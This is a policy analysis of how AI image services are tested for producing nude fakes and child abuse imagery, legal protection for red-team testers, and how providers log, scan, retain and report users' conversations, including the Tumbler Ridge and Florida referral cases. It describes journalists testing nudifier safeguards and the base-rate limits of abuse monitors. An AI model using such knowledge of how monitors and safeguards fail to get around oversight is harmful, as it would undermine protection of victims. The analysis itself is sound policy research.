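Testing a nudification site is different because undressing people is what the site sells. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), written with Benjamin Shultz, reports a check of the ten most-visited sites on 2 December 2026, the day the ban began to apply. Nine still opened in Germany and Italy that morning. The ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide, according to the traffic analysis company Similarweb.

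The ban allows tools with adequate safeguards, so a site that still opens may be legal. The journalists therefore also tested all ten sites by uploading a photorealistic AI-generated image of a woman. None rejected the image for its content, eight started undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Six is probably a minimum, since the other sites may well produce a nude image after payment.

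The test showed that someone with a realistic picture of a woman could get a fake nude from most of these sites in one visit. It did not show that any site broke the ban by making that fake nude, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the picture doesn't exist. A site's owner could also claim that his software had recognised the picture as artificial, or that it would have blocked a picture of a real woman who had asked the site not to use her face. Neither claim is very plausible for a site that advertises undressing people in uploaded photos, but the test can't rule them out.

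The sites' main way of checking consent seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up warning asking users to confirm that they have it. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), Shultz said of this check, "Check one box and you're free to commit all the crimes you would like". Mantzarlis is more cautious, writing that it is not clear whether the sites can actually prevent non-consensual images. A visitor who tests a site with a photo of an invented woman can see the checkbox but can't tell whether staff review uploads and close accounts after someone ticks it.

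The checkbox was already common before the ban. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that tested nudification sites with pictures generated by ChatGPT, found that some sites warned users about consent but none verified that consent had been given. The two tests may have covered different sites, so they can't show whether any particular site had improved.

Outside tests can sometimes reveal a little about how a site works. At least two of the ten sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the label is right, those sites were not relying on a large provider that could have refused the request or closed their account. The journalists had only the sites' labels as evidence. A regulator with access to the servers could check which model the sites used.

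### When the test itself would be a crime

Neither team's method can safely be used to test for sexual images of children. A child can't consent to the test, and in the UK a realistic picture of an invented child is as illegal as a picture of a real one. The tester is most exposed to prosecution when he finds that a safeguard fails, because he has then made an illegal picture.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) warns that testers could commit an offence by inadvertently creating criminal imagery. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" from such testing of their own products, or at significant legal risk if they do it. This includes tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images of adults.

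Testers can look for indirect evidence instead. Thorn suggests that a model able to draw both a child and a naked adult should be presumed able to combine them. This is a sensible warning to developers, but it doesn't help much in comparing live services, because many general image models can draw both, including some whose services refuse every forbidden request. Knowing that a developer removed pictures of children from the training data is also a poor substitute for testing the model. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) includes an account of preliminary work from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. In that work, filtering out about 94% of the data for a concept such as children did not stop a model from drawing a child wearing glasses.

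#### Authorised testing in the UK

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a legal defence for people they have authorised to test technology. The test must investigate whether someone made or adapted the technology to produce prohibited material, or whether people could use it to do so. The defence can cover making and possessing sexual images of children, and creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults. An earlier version of the bill covered only child sexual abuse material. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that ministers widened it to include images of adults and text such as advice on grooming children.

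Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK government wanted this option in case an authorised tester seriously failed to follow the safety rules. Parliament must approve the regulations that set up the scheme, but it doesn't vote on who receives an authorisation.

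The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect anyone until ministers make the regulations, which they apparently had not done by early December. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The Act does not exclude journalists or academics, but they would need a minister's permission, which is awkward for anyone whose work includes criticising the government's enforcement.

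The scheme also depends on companies wanting to test. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed it but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. A defence removes one reason for a careful company to avoid testing, but it doesn't require a careless company to test.

#### Proposals for a safe harbour in the United States

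American testers had no federal protection when Mithani wrote in September 2025. Arkansas had made an exception for them in its law on possessing child sexual abuse material, but a state can't exempt anyone from federal law. Thorn's engineers therefore relied on outside partners with permission to store and review the material, and had to wait for the partners' feedback when a model did not perform as expected. One engineer said they would do more testing if they knew which parts were legally risky.

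Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. It would cover red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix it. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for cybersecurity researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Pfefferkorn returned to the subject at the height of the Grok scandal, and Newser reports that she urged Congress to hold hearings immediately.

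The main risk is that offenders will pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting the safe harbour to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would make the safe harbour harder to abuse, but it would exclude the people most likely to test a service against its owner's wishes. The Reuters reporters, for example, had no contract with xAI. A law could instead protect independent researchers who register in advance and follow strict rules on storing and deleting images, although somebody would have to vet them.

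OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks states for a safe harbour that includes red teaming, and asks the federal government for clear protection for "good-faith image-based red teaming". It also asks states to make clear that deliberately prompting an AI model for child sexual abuse material is a crime even if the model refuses. The two requests to states need to go together, because if a state adopted only the second, a tester could be in legal trouble even when the model refused.

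Congress could also set up tests without deciding who may run them. PRIA's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to set benchmarks within 90 days and start a voluntary testing programme for vendors within 180 days. PRIA's summary mentions no immunity for testers.

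Some people doubt that the law is what holds every company back. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that policy needs to change, but is not convinced that xAI was much interested in making its model safer. The Reuters test partly supports that doubt, at least for images of adults. Any company could have found the same problem in an afternoon, without a new law, by asking nine willing employees to upload their own photos.

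### Donated photos

Mantzarlis proposes a version of the Reuters method for nudification sites. Adults would donate real photos of themselves, and testers with legal protection would upload them. Alternatively, he suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process images.

A photo donated by a real, identifiable woman would answer some of the objections to the invented woman, because a site could no longer say that there was nobody to protect. If the tester gave no proof of her consent and the site digitally undressed her anyway, the test would show that the site didn't require proof. It would not show that the site had made a non-consensual image, since she had agreed to the test, and the site might point out that the user who ticked its consent box was telling the truth. But a ticked box would still fall short of the reliable proof of consent that the EU regulation's preamble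 expects.

The donor would have to accept before the test that her photo and the fake nude might one day become public. Both would be on the company's server, and companies of this kind have leaked their customers' images before. Even if the tester deleted his own copies, he couldn't make the site delete the ones it holds. The method can't extend to children, because no one should ask them to take that risk for a test.

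Authorised testers in the UK might not legally need donors. The Act's defence can cover creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, so ministers could in principle allow a test using a woman's photo without her knowledge. That might protect the tester from prosecution, but it would not protect the woman, and ministers would be wise to forbid it in the conditions.

### How often people ask

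Even a perfect test can't measure how many forbidden images a service makes, because that also depends on how many requests for them it receives. Suppose a strict service receives a million such requests a month and fulfils 1% of them, while a lax one receives 5,000 and fulfils 82%. The strict service makes 10,000 images and the lax one 4,100. Testing would correctly show that the lax service has worse safeguards, but closing it would remove fewer than a third of the images.

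Website traffic is the closest measure of demand available to outsiders, but it is a rough one. Ten leading nudification sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, compared with 38 million for the ten most-visited sites a year later. Demand has probably grown, but the two lists may contain different sites, so the figures don't show that it nearly quadrupled. A single visit may also produce no images or dozens. The October 2026 figures can't show the ban's effect because the ban didn't apply until December.

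Traffic figures are even less useful for Grok or ChatGPT, where most visitors want something else entirely. Only the provider receives all the requests.

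## What providers log, scan and keep

A provider receives every request but can later review only the ones it has kept. Most large providers store conversations for weeks or longer and check them for rule violations, a process they call abuse monitoring.

### From a stored conversation to a closed account

Businesses can use the Gemini API to build Google's models into their own products. According to its *Additional usage policies*, Google keeps each prompt sent through the API, any material sent with it and the model's answer for 55 days. Software scans this traffic for forbidden content such as harassment and sexually explicit material. When the software flags something, an authorised employee may read it and confirm or correct the software's classification. Google may then email the customer to ask what they are doing. It may also limit their use or suspend them temporarily, and for serious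 violations it may permanently close their access to Gemini and other Google services.

A provider needs stored conversations to find patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt, hoping one will work.

Companies differ in who may read a conversation and why. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read the business conversations it keeps under this policy. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. xAI (2025) lets a limited number of staff read conversations with Grok, both to investigate misuse and to improve the model. Google's reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read a share of consumer chats to improve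 Gemini. A reviewer at either company may therefore read a chat that nobody suspected of misuse. These are the companies' own descriptions, which users cannot check.

### How long a conversation lasts

The retention periods for consumer products come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and xAI's May 2025 page on Grok. OpenAI's *Your data* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* cover the APIs.

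| Service | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
| Claude | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years, and their safety scores up to 7 |
| Gemini app | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period | 72 hours for temporary chats; up to 3 years for chats that a reviewer has read |
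| Grok app | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for safety, security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; nothing under zero data retention, apart from suspected CSAM |
| Gemini API | 55 days for abuse monitoring | |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years, and its safety scores up to 7; other periods by agreement |

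Private modes mostly hide a chat from the user's history. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and xAI may take up to 30 days to delete a "Private Chat" with Grok. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and its staff may read them to protect users and the public.

Providers may also keep material after a user deletes a chat. If a ChatGPT user has saved a picture separately from the chat that produced it, deleting the chat leaves the picture on OpenAI's servers. If a reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it, though the company disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to contractors.

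Anthropic's longest retention period is for the scores its safety software gives to flagged conversations. The company may keep a score for five years after deleting the conversation, and during that time neither the user nor a new reviewer could check whether the software was right.

### Who gets zero data retention

Some business customers can arrange for a provider to store no prompts or answers once it has replied. OpenAI must approve each customer, which then becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules. Someone who makes a forbidden picture through such a customer's app may leave no copy in OpenAI's logs, though the app's owner may have one.

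The main exception to zero data retention is for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI scans the images and files that API customers send, and it keeps any image that looks like CSAM for a person to check.

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to end zero data retention for its most capable models by requiring 30 days of storage for every customer's data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, and that banks, law firms and healthcare providers could not adopt them. In August OpenAI announced that its customers could keep zero data retention (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Two weeks later Anthropic partly reversed its decision. Its *Covered Models* page still sets 30 days as the default, but eligible customers can have zero data retention temporarily while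 the company introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage.

Ordinary users gained nothing from this. Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations before June and still does, and no individual subscriber has Microsoft's bargaining power.

### What providers say they find

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports on cases of misuse that they select. OpenAI said that by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks in under two years. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The reports help readers learn about attackers' methods, but most of the cases concern hacking, fraud and propaganda, and there is little about people who make sexual fakes of a colleague.

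Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans. These totals are hard to interpret because one spammer can open thousands of accounts and a company may ban people for reasons unrelated to harmful content.

The most systematic figures concern CSAM, because American law requires companies to report it. A provider that has actual knowledge of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), as Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* NCMEC is a nonprofit that runs the national reporting system, the CyberTipline, and passes reports to the police. The provider must also keep what it reported for a year, and the largest companies risk a fine of up to $850,000 the first time they knowingly fail to report.

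The same law does not require companies to search for CSAM. One reason is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the state. If Congress ordered providers to search everyone's files, a court could treat a provider as a government agent that had searched without a warrant, and exclude the evidence. Companies that search do so voluntarily, and a company that never searches will have little to report. The reporting duty also doesn't cover sexual fakes of adults.

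#### Why a million reports did not mean a million images

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the increase in 2025 came from Amazon's AI business, which filed about 1.1 million reports. Amazon had been checking the data it planned to use for training models, most of it from the public web, against a database of known abuse images. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that these reports were matches to known pictures of real victims and did not involve anyone using an AI tool to make a picture.

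Amazon's reports also contained no information that police could act on, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*. A company that scrapes a picture from the web usually can't tell who put it there. An NCMEC official called Amazon "really an outlier", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material* adds that Amazon deliberately over-reports to avoid missing anything, and accepts many false matches as a result. In 2025, Amazon and its subsidiaries filed 1,120,171 reports of suspected CSAM and 26,500 of confirmed CSAM. An unconfirmed match may still be correct, so the difference between these figures is not a count of false alarms.

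Of the other 400,000 or so AI-related reports, just over 7,000 were about users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, and another 30,000 were about people who had tried to generate it from something they uploaded. These reports are the closest to private use of an AI tool, and together they make up about 2.5% of the headline figure.

OpenAI's reports rose almost as steeply. It filed 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026. The 2024 reports covered 3,252 pieces of content, more than three per report, while the 2025 reports covered 74,559, or about one each. The number of reports therefore grew 79-fold, while the amount of content grew 23-fold. OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or picture, and that its totals include follow-up reports.

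A 23-fold increase is still very large. Some of it may reflect more abuse, but ChatGPT also gained many users over the same year, and people could do more with images. Better detection would also raise the total, even if users behaved as before. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to publish how many images it scanned, which tools it used, and how often its reviewers agreed with the software. Similarly, a company may file few reports because its users rarely break the rules or because it does little scanning.

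### Why most flags can be wrong

When a provider scans for something rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if its detector rarely flags innocent conversations. Suppose users have 100 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them (1 in 100,000) contain a violation. A detector that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations would flag 950 violations and about 100,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

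The same calculation applies to wrongful refusals, but a refused user only loses an answer, while a false flag can lead to a stranger reading the conversation.

The provider could run a second, more careful check on only the flagged conversations. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the real violations and only 1% of the false alarms, and a reviewer then spends five minutes on each remaining conversation.

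| | First detector only | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations flagged | 950 | 855 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 46% |
| Real violations missed | 50 | 145 |
| Reviewers' time per day | 8,400 hours | 155 hours |

The second check reduces the number of full-time reviewers needed from about 1,050 to 20. But it adds 95 missed violations a day, and strangers still read about 365,000 innocent conversations a year.

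The result also depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both are programs trained on similar examples, both may well flag the crime novel by mistake. If the second check let through 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, only about 4% of the remaining flags would be right. A human reviewer is more likely to recognise a novel.

Real figures could be much better or worse than these. Software that looks for copies of known abuse images usually makes far fewer mistakes than software that judges whether a threat is serious. Providers rarely publish the numbers needed for the calculation. Cheon and colleagues cite Christakis (2026), who found that error rates are largely undisclosed for decisions that can lead to a report to the police.

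### What stored conversations cost in privacy

The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows how little control users have over stored chats. In 2025 the newspaper persuaded a court to make OpenAI preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, in case they contained evidence. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT subscribers and most API customers, but not those with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not store their conversations. It ended on 26 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company still held some data from April to September in October 2025, and most of its staff could not access it. If a user deleted a chat in May after reading that it would be gone within 30 days, OpenAI may still have kept it for months or longer.

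OpenAI keeps tens of billions of chats, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), and in January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring it to give 20 million of them, with identifying details removed, to the news publishers suing it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the sample from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. The judge found that users' privacy had been adequately weighed against the chats' relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Two months later a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

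Removing the account holder's name helps, but people type a great deal about themselves and others into a chatbot, and software can miss some of it. Neither the users whose chats were in the sample nor the friends and colleagues they wrote about had done anything to become involved in a copyright dispute.

OpenAI has faced complaints about deleting data as well as keeping it. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish the company for allegedly destroying chat logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

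Other risks come from outsiders and contractors. In November 2025 hackers obtained names, email addresses and locations of OpenAI users in a breach involving Mixpanel, an analytics company, according to a complaint described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). The complaint lists account details but not conversations. The leaks from smaller sexual image services were far worse because they exposed the pictures themselves. Another lawsuit alleges that trackers in ChatGPT sent users' queries to Meta and Google (PPC Land, *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google*, 2026). In September 2026 two users sued OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at outside firms had read millions of conversations (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

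#### Whether people hold back

People may also stop asking questions if they think someone is watching. The best-known evidence predates chatbots. In a 2016 paper in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Views fell sharply. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble.

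Reading about terrorism is legal, so these studies suggest that surveillance can discourage innocent people from lawful reading. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because in 2013 the state was doing the watching, the news was sensational, and people tell a chatbot things they would never look up in an encyclopedia. Cheon and colleagues cite research by Tran and others (2025), which found that users considered their chatbot conversations sensitive and cared whether anyone had asked for their consent before sharing them. This finding is about attitudes and doesn't show how many people would censor themselves.

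Monitoring is meant to deter some uses. If the man with the holiday photo doesn't upload it because the provider might notice, the policy has worked. But monitoring may also deter someone who is afraid of his own violent thoughts and wants help with them, and a provider can't count the conversations that people avoid for either reason.

### What logs are good for

Stored conversations are most useful for catching people who repeatedly make forbidden requests. In the invented example, an ordinary user with 300 conversations in a month would receive 0.3 false flags on average and would have almost no chance of receiving ten. Someone who made 40 forbidden requests would receive about 38 flags. A provider that counts flags per account can therefore find that person with far fewer false alarms than one that judges each conversation alone. The crime novelist might also receive ten flags, because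 his work triggers the detector in the same way every time, so a person still has to review the account before closing it.

This could matter a lot if a few users account for much of the private misuse, as they did in the public requests that Fontana and colleagues studied. Logs also help a company notice when someone else has taken over an account. Willing reports that, without monitoring traffic, Anthropic found it hard to detect some misuse involving stolen business credentials.

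Investigators can use a log to connect a picture to a person. OpenAI's reports to NCMEC may contain the image along with information about the user and the child. Amazon's million reports lacked that information about the user and the child. If the picture shows a real child, such information could lead the police to someone who is being abused now.

A log can be equally useful in court. To prove that the man created the picture intentionally, a prompt with the colleague's name in it is better evidence than a file on a laptop. The log can also help the defence by showing that he asked for an ordinary portrait of her and the model produced a nude one, or that the request came from somebody else's phone.

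The police don't often ask for such records. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. In the same period, it sent NCMEC more than 800 reports for every content request it received. The company's own scanning raised nearly all the suspicions, and material it doesn't look for will seldom reach the police this way.

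Thirty days is also short compared with the time it can take a victim to learn of a fake. If the colleague finds out after four months, and the man deleted the chat on the day he made the picture, the provider has probably erased its copy unless the software flagged it. American investigators can ask a provider to preserve an account for 90 days while they seek a warrant, but only once they know whose account to name. A longer period for everyone would save more of this evidence, but it would also keep a vast number of innocent conversations within reach of hackers and litigants. Keeping only flagged conversations for longer, as Anthropic does, is a reasonable compromise, although it preserves a victim's evidence only if the detector recognised the abuse.

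### Logging by law in China

Chinese law requires much of what American providers do voluntarily. Its 2023 rules on AI-made and AI-edited media require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number, and to check what users enter and what the system produces. Providers must also keep logs, for at least six months under the cybersecurity law, and report illegal content to the authorities. A second set of rules, in force since August 2023, requires generative AI services to warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law, and to report them. Under a 2024 technical standard, a service should suspend anyone who enters illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day.

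One provision that comes close to the case of the man and his colleague requires a service that edits faces or voices to prompt the user to inform the person concerned and get their separate consent. The provider doesn't have to confirm that the user did so, and the prompt may therefore achieve no more than the checkbox on a nudification site. Unlike on such a site, though, the man has given the service his real identity, so the police could trace him if his colleague complained.

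The rules cover far more than sexual fakes, and also require providers to keep out content that the government considers a threat to state power or national unity. In *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu found that models from China refused political questions much more often than models from elsewhere. The same filters and logs can be used against both sexual fakes and political content, so the government can forbid more subjects without building anything new.

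There is no good public evidence on whether the rules have reduced forbidden output in private use. Measuring a reduction would require a count from before 2023 or a comparison with similar services outside the rules, and the Chinese authorities have published neither. The refusals that Pan and Xu measured show that the rules can change a chatbot's answers, but not how many determined users went elsewhere.

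A Shanghai case suggests that some services ignored the rules, and that the state will read private chats when it prosecutes such services. In September 2025 a court convicted two developers of the companion app AlienChat of producing obscene material for profit. The evidence included sexual conversations, unseen by other users, between paying customers and the app's invented characters.

Other governments could copy much of this system. Ansari judges that 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models already rely on technology in commercial use. But that rating assumes that the company cooperates and the user has modest skill, and the owner of a nudification site has strong reasons not to cooperate. China's rules also apply to services offered to the public in China, not to everyone who downloads a Chinese model. Alibaba has to check what people in China make with its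 chatbot, but not what a nudification site in Europe makes with a downloaded copy of its Qwen model.

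## When a private conversation is reported to the police

When a provider's staff read an alarming conversation, they can close the account and also call the police. Cheon and colleagues call a report that the authorities did not request a proactive referral. The suspicion in a referral starts at the company, which has picked out the conversation by its own criteria, whereas police who arrive with a warrant already suspect someone. In the two best-known cases, one company decided against a referral and another decided to make one.

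### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had been discussing gun violence. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the review in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral at the time.

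She added that OpenAI would refer the same account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to make its criteria more flexible, so that a referral no longer requires the user to mention a target, a weapon or a date. The work began several months before the letter, and so before the attack. O'Leary did not say when the looser criteria took effect, or whether OpenAI had used them to recheck accounts it had already banned.

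The ban also failed to keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but it found this user's second account only after the user was publicly named as the killer. A ban can leave a provider knowing less about a dangerous user, because the provider no longer sees what they write unless it recognises them when they return.

#### The lawsuits

The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) describes 30 new lawsuits by witnesses to the shooting. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said they were the result of OpenAI walking away from mediation. On 21 September the province filed its own suit in California. It asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. (The RCMP is Canada's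 federal police force.)

That allegation is hard to prove. The province would need to show what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, eight months before the attack. They might have found weapons and removed them, or interviewed someone who denied everything and found no grounds to go further. The conversations would help a court judge which was more likely. O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is about the company's policy and is not an admission that a referral would have prevented the attack.

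*BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026) reports that Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, said the case showed an "urgent need for strong national safeguards" on AI. Two bills before Canada's Parliament, one on AI and one on online harms, lapsed in January 2025, so neither was law when OpenAI reviewed the account.

### The Florida arrest

According to the arrest report, the second case began at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, when a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote to Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she was about to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Anthropic's software flagged the messages and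 that its reviewers thought them serious enough to alert the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She is charged with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she had told his deputies that she used Claude like a diary.

Nearly all of this account comes from the sheriff's office, which was also the alleged target, and a charge does not establish guilt. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not confirmed the case by 5 October.

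If the report is accurate, the referral is easy to defend. In the messages, she named a target, mentioned a weapon and suggested that she would act at once. Unlike a reviewer at Anthropic, the police could check whether the gun existed.

The prosecution is harder to defend. Florida's law covers a threat sent in any manner in which another person may view it. A message to Claude might qualify because Anthropic's staff can read flagged conversations, whereas a page in a paper diary normally would not. The company's monitoring would then satisfy one element of the crime. The woman could cite *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a threats case must show the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat. Someone who thought she was writing in a diary may not have considered that anyone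 would read it.

Cheon and colleagues propose separating the decision to report a conversation from the decision to punish the user for it. A judge would have to approve any use of a reported conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself, and could ask whether she had done anything beyond writing it. Prosecutors could still use it as evidence of other crimes in the ordinary way. They model the proposal on an American rule that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients. Under the proposal, a company could call the police about someone in crisis with less risk that she goes to prison because of the call alone.

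### What American law allows

The main American law on the subject, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids email and messaging companies from handing over what their users write, and the police usually need a warrant to get it. One exception allows a company to disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

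The exception allows a company to report a threat but doesn't require it to. A company that reads a threat and keeps quiet doesn't break the Act. Nor does one that calls the police about a threat that turns out to be a joke, as long as it honestly believed there was an emergency. Companies must, however, report CSAM when they find it. OpenAI (2026) applies almost the same emergency test when the police ask for a user's data without a warrant or other legal order.

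It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it for messages between people. If it does not, providers have more freedom to disclose conversations, and the main limits may be their own privacy policies. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis, whom Cheon and colleagues cite, objects that companies now make these decisions privately and in large numbers under a framework designed for email. Chatbot providers may use software to look for signs of users' state of mind in millions of conversations, which email providers had little reason to do.

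### Whether providers should have a duty to warn

Some lawyers think permission to report is too weak. Their model is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student, Prosenjit Poddar, had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go, and about two months later he killed Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

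Anat Lior proposed in an April 2026 Lawfare essay, summarised by Cheon and colleagues, that AI companies could owe a similar duty, narrow and assessed case by case. The argument is strongest when an employee has already read the conversation and thinks the user is dangerous. By then, monitoring has done most of its damage to the user's privacy, and the company may be the only one that knows of the danger. Without a duty, the company alone decides whether a possible victim gets any protection.

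A therapist, though, has met the patient, can ask follow-up questions, and is trained to judge the answers. A reviewer at an AI company has only text from a stranger, who may be writing a novel. As with other rare violations, most of the flags the reviewer sees may be false. The company also rarely knows how to contact the person in danger, so in practice a duty to warn would mostly mean calling the police. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* did call the police, but that did not prevent the killing.

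Liability would also push companies towards reporting too much. If they can be successfully sued for staying silent but not for making a needless report, a cautious legal department will send the police any doubtful case. Legislators could reduce this pressure by protecting companies from lawsuits over reasonable decisions not to report, as well as over reasonable reports. They would still have to choose whether the duty to report depends on what a company knew or on what it should have known. The first option rewards companies that don't look, and the second pushes every company to monitor conversations.

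A duty to report might also lead some of the people it is meant to reach to hide their plans from the chatbot, which then couldn't help calm them down. Cheon and colleagues cite research in which patients hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercive treatment.

Such a duty also might not have applied in Tumbler Ridge. A California therapist can now be liable for failing to protect a victim only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. OpenAI says its reviewers found no credible and imminent plan, and the public record does not show that the user named anyone. A law broad enough to require a referral in that case would also cover many people who talk about gun violence without a target or a date, almost none of whom will shoot anyone.

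### Eight criteria for a referral

Cheon and colleagues set out when a referral could be justified and checked whether companies' published policies show what conditions they apply. They used the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people share information within a context, such as a medical consultation, and that the context's norms determine who may pass it on and under what conditions. Sending the information to a new recipient or using it for a new purpose therefore needs its own justification, even if it was never strictly secret.

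These criteria for reporting a conversation to the police come partly from three sets of American rules that allow someone to break a confidence to prevent harm: the health privacy rules, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. A referral that fails a "required" criterion can't be justified, while one that fails a "presumptive" criterion can be justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance.

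In October 2026 the researchers collected policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and they analysed 27 documents.

| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies had published |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
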